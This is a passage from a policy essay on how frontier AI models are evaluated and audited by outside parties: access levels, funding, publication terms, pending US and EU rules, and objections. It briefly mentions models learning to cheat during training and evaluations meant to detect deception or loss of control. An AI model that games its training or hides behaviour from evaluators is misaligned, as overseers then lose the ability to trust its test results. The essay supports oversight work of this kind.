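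The case for deeper access has more direct evidence than the case for funding reform. In experiments on AI models, methods that use a model's internals found problems that prompting missed. The evidence that a common fund makes reports more honest comes from other industries.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, because a developer that sees them could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and spoil the test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) treats this and the developer's reluctance to hand over its model as two sides of the same problem. One technical answer is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer where the evaluator can run the test on the model without either party seeing the other's material. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient and less burdensome before developers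 and evaluators can rely on them at scale. Until then, a contract could bar the developer from keeping or training on the questions, though a breach would be hard to detect.

Someone also has to settle disputes between evaluators and developers. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record a plan before testing, with the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they need. If the developer refused a request for information, it would have to propose an alternative, and an independent arbitrator would make a binding decision. The evaluator could also issue a formal finding of insufficient evidence. A developer would gain less by withholding records, because its refusal would appear in the result.

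Evaluators who have access to a model now may lose it later. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government institutes. They found that evaluators who designed tests without controlling the computing power, funding or model access had at most partial independence. They count a provider's free credits as only partial control because the provider can withdraw them. Access rules should therefore prevent developers from withdrawing access because of a report's conclusions.

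### What evaluators may publish

Most proposals on publication would let developers protect secrets but not change evaluators' conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues would not let a company use confidentiality rules to suppress important findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let companies correct factual errors through a set procedure. METR's agreement with Anthropic already limits redactions to agreed categories, but other evaluators have weaker terms.

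It matters whether a developer comments before or after the evaluator settles its findings. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 under an unpaid agreement, and Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A reader of the summary alone can't tell what, if anything, Anthropic changed. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the company would respond after the evaluator had reached its final findings. A panel of evaluators who took no part in the original work would consider any technical dispute, and unresolved points would stay in the record. An evaluator could get much of the same benefit by publishing the changes the developer requested and identifying which ones it accepted.

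Readers also need to know what an evaluation didn't cover. METR stated in its summary for Opus 5.5 that the summary covered the model's ability to speed up AI research, but not whether the model behaved as intended. This helps prevent people from citing a narrow result as a general approval. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a proposal on a Canadian government website, lists five minimum items: the test's purpose, its method, the model's version and settings, the limits of the findings, and conflicts of interest. The list doesn't separately mention who could edit the report, so an evaluator could disclose all five items without revealing that someone else had the right to approve it.

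Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the developer and the oversight body should get the full report, regulators or courts should get it when they need to act, and the public should get a short statement of the scope, overall result and limitations. The public statement should be a minimum. METR already publishes far more than that about some models, so a rule that made the short statement the norm could leave the public worse informed.

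*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes labels for how much an auditor was able to establish. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, runs the audit nonprofit AVERI, and many of the other contributors work for evaluators. They define four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 is the best practice of January 2026. As Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) explains, it involves some third-party testing but limited access.
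- AAL-2 requires more confidential information and less reliance on the company's word, and covers the company as a whole. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

These levels describe the whole audit, whereas AL1 to AL3 describe the access an evaluator gets to test a model. Neither scale measures safety. An AAL-2 audit could conclude that a company is dangerous, so a developer would mislead people by advertising the audit's level without its conclusion.

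The paper also recommends that findings lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model. Brundage and his colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to enforce these standards. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

### What binds developers, and when

According to Kalkar and colleagues' survey of American laws up to October 2026, no law requires a frontier developer to hire an outside auditor before 2028. The table shows the main rules.

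| Rule | Status | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to companies that sign it | Adequate access, information and time for qualified outside evaluators | How deep "appropriate" access must be |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; applies from 1 January 2028 | Yearly independent audits of frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Which body approves the auditors |
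| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026; designation by 2028 | Expertise, independence and documented methods from evaluators that want state designation | Whether any developer uses them |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026; registration by 2029 | Registration of AI auditors with the state | Which systems and risks they cover |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Registration by developers, among other duties | Evaluators' terms |
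| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Outside assessment of very large developers every six months | Everything, until Congress passes it |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | A pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Enforcement |

The EU Code has the most specific rule on time. Charnock and colleagues report that it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. It is much vaguer on access, because "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. If they are right, a developer could argue that AL1, which lets evaluators send prompts and read answers, is enough. Signatories must also document outside evaluations in their model reports, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

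Illinois has the strongest American law, SB 315, but its wording leaves room for weak audits. The law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. However, developers will commission the audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An auditor that owns no shares in a developer could still depend on it for repeat work, as auditors in Gujarat depended on the firms they audited before the reforms. A strict definition of financial independence could help, as could having a state body assign the auditor.

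Developers must also publish summaries of the Illinois audits. A summary that the auditor has written or approved would be more useful than one by the developer's communications staff. The audits cover compliance and the assessment of catastrophic risk. If they mostly check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, a developer with a vague framework will pass easily. SaferAI's scores suggest that many frameworks are vague.

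California's SB 813 regulates evaluators but does not require developers to hire them. Developers may want a designated evaluator anyway if buyers, insurers or courts give weight to its findings. Connecticut's voluntary pilot, with up to five approved evaluators, creates such an incentive by giving verified companies some evidentiary support in civil cases. But this also gives companies a reason to choose the most lenient evaluator. Virginia has ordered a study, and Ohio legislators have proposed a voluntary licence that the state could revoke if an evaluator lost its independence.

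New York's RAISE Act mainly covers what developers themselves must publish and report. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its starting date, and WXXI News reported in October that developers must register from November 2026. Apollo Research (2026) lists the act among laws whose aims could suffer if evaluators don't get deeper access. Kalkar and colleagues leave it out of their survey of rules on independent verification.

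The FRONTIER AI Act would do more than any of these state laws. The Department of Commerce would license evaluators, and CAISI, the federal testing centre, would develop evaluation standards. The act has sponsors from both parties but was still a bill in October. The Great American AI Act would also require audits every six months, by auditors licensed by CAISI, and would override some state AI laws. If it overrode SB 315, Illinois's audit requirement might end before the first audit took place.

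Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. NPR reports that they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, so a company would not break the law by hiring a friendly auditor or none at all, though critics could cite its public promise.

### Objections

An evaluator given a model without safeguards could misuse it, and one who works for several developers could carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of this security risk by keeping the model on their own servers and giving evaluators temporary accounts, limited permissions and rooms for reading documents on site. Other industries already do this, but the same measures can give a developer control over the evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026)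 warns that too much control over evaluators' access, notes or records could damage their independence. A third party could hold the notes so that the developer can't use them to learn what the report will say before it is written.

Developers have to spend staff time supervising evaluators, and giving them 20 business days may delay a release. The model may also change so much in that time that the results no longer apply to the released version. Developers should be able to afford the audits. If an audit cost $2 million, an invented figure, the smallest developer that SB 315 covers would spend 0.4% of its revenue on one audit a year, or 0.8% on two. Delay is a more serious problem than the expense for a company competing with others, and gives it the strongest reason to offer evaluators four days instead of 20.

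**Too few people qualify as evaluators.** Suppose a law covered eight developers, each needing two audits a year by a team of six working for ten weeks. That is 960 person-weeks, or about 21 people working full time. Those people would also need expertise in several fields, security checks and no close ties to the industry. Kalkar and colleagues observe that a large share of the qualified people already work for developers as staff or contractors. A law could start with a few developers and narrow audits, then expand as more people qualified, but lowering the standard of independence to fill posts would defeat the law's purpose.

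One objection to regulating evaluations is that the methods are too immature to write into law. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that broader tests of AI systems introduce more sources of variation, and called the result "a mess". A law that named today's benchmarks would soon require tests that every new model passes or that measure the wrong thing. Kalkar and colleagues propose adding obligations only as researchers validate the methods, and requiring evaluators to disclose when no reliable method exists. The objection has little force against rules on payment, access and publication, because a legislature can require a report to state who paid for it without knowing how to measure deception.

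**Capture by the industry.** Regulators and auditors can come to serve the companies they oversee. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that AI evaluators already do. Licensing could make this worse if the approved evaluators and the developers share friends, employers and ideas about which risks matter. Changing evaluators regularly reduces familiarity, but a similar rule in Gujarat wasn't enough. Blind checks on evaluators' work would probably do more. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' normal assignments, so that they don't know when someone is checking them.

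Developers can also shape the law. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the Forum's members. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Few evaluations could establish an imminent risk of that size, so the government could rarely act under the bill.

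**Neglect of everyday harms.** The main laws and bills concentrate on catastrophes. Kalkar and colleagues object that most organisations need to know how a system works in their own setting. A model hardly needs an outside audit to draft emails, but the same model might need one to screen job applicants. Some of the group work for evaluation organisations that could gain from a broader mandate, but their objection is fair, because an employer can't learn about discrimination from an audit of a frontier model's hacking ability. Separate audits of uses such as hiring would be better than a broader frontier audit, since the two kinds of audit need different experts and evidence. Developers would still have to give the auditors who study these uses some information about the model.

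### A model independence statement

If developers and governments followed these proposals, an evaluator's report might begin with a paragraph like the one below. The evaluation and its figures are invented.

> The state evaluation fund chose us to assess Model X and paid us a flat fee of $1.8 million. We have no other business with the developer, and no member of our team or their immediate family owns its shares. We had 22 business days to test the release version and a version without safeguards. For both versions, we could read the reasoning and internal activity and retrain the model. The developer kept no copy of our test questions. It refused to show us its training records, and the arbitrator upheld the refusal, so we could not check whether training had rewarded cheating. We did not assess how the developer uses the model internally. The developer could correct facts and request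 redactions in three agreed categories, but could not approve or change our conclusions. It requested seven redactions and withdrew two after we objected. The other five cover security settings and do not affect our conclusions, although one removes evidence for our second finding. Our findings no longer apply if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools. The developer may not withdraw our access because of anything in this report.

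Most of these statements could be checked and found false, which makes them more useful than a claim to be "independent". The fund's accounts would show the fee, and the developer could dispute the number of redactions. The oversight body could check a random sample of statements against the contracts. Readers would also know which reassurances the report did not give. For example, good results elsewhere in the report would not reassure someone worried that Model X had learned to cheat during training.

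Evaluators with terms like METR's or Apollo's could publish much of this paragraph today. The first sentence would be true only after a new law, because no such fund exists. An auditor working under the Illinois law in 2028 would probably have to write instead that the developer had chosen and paid it.
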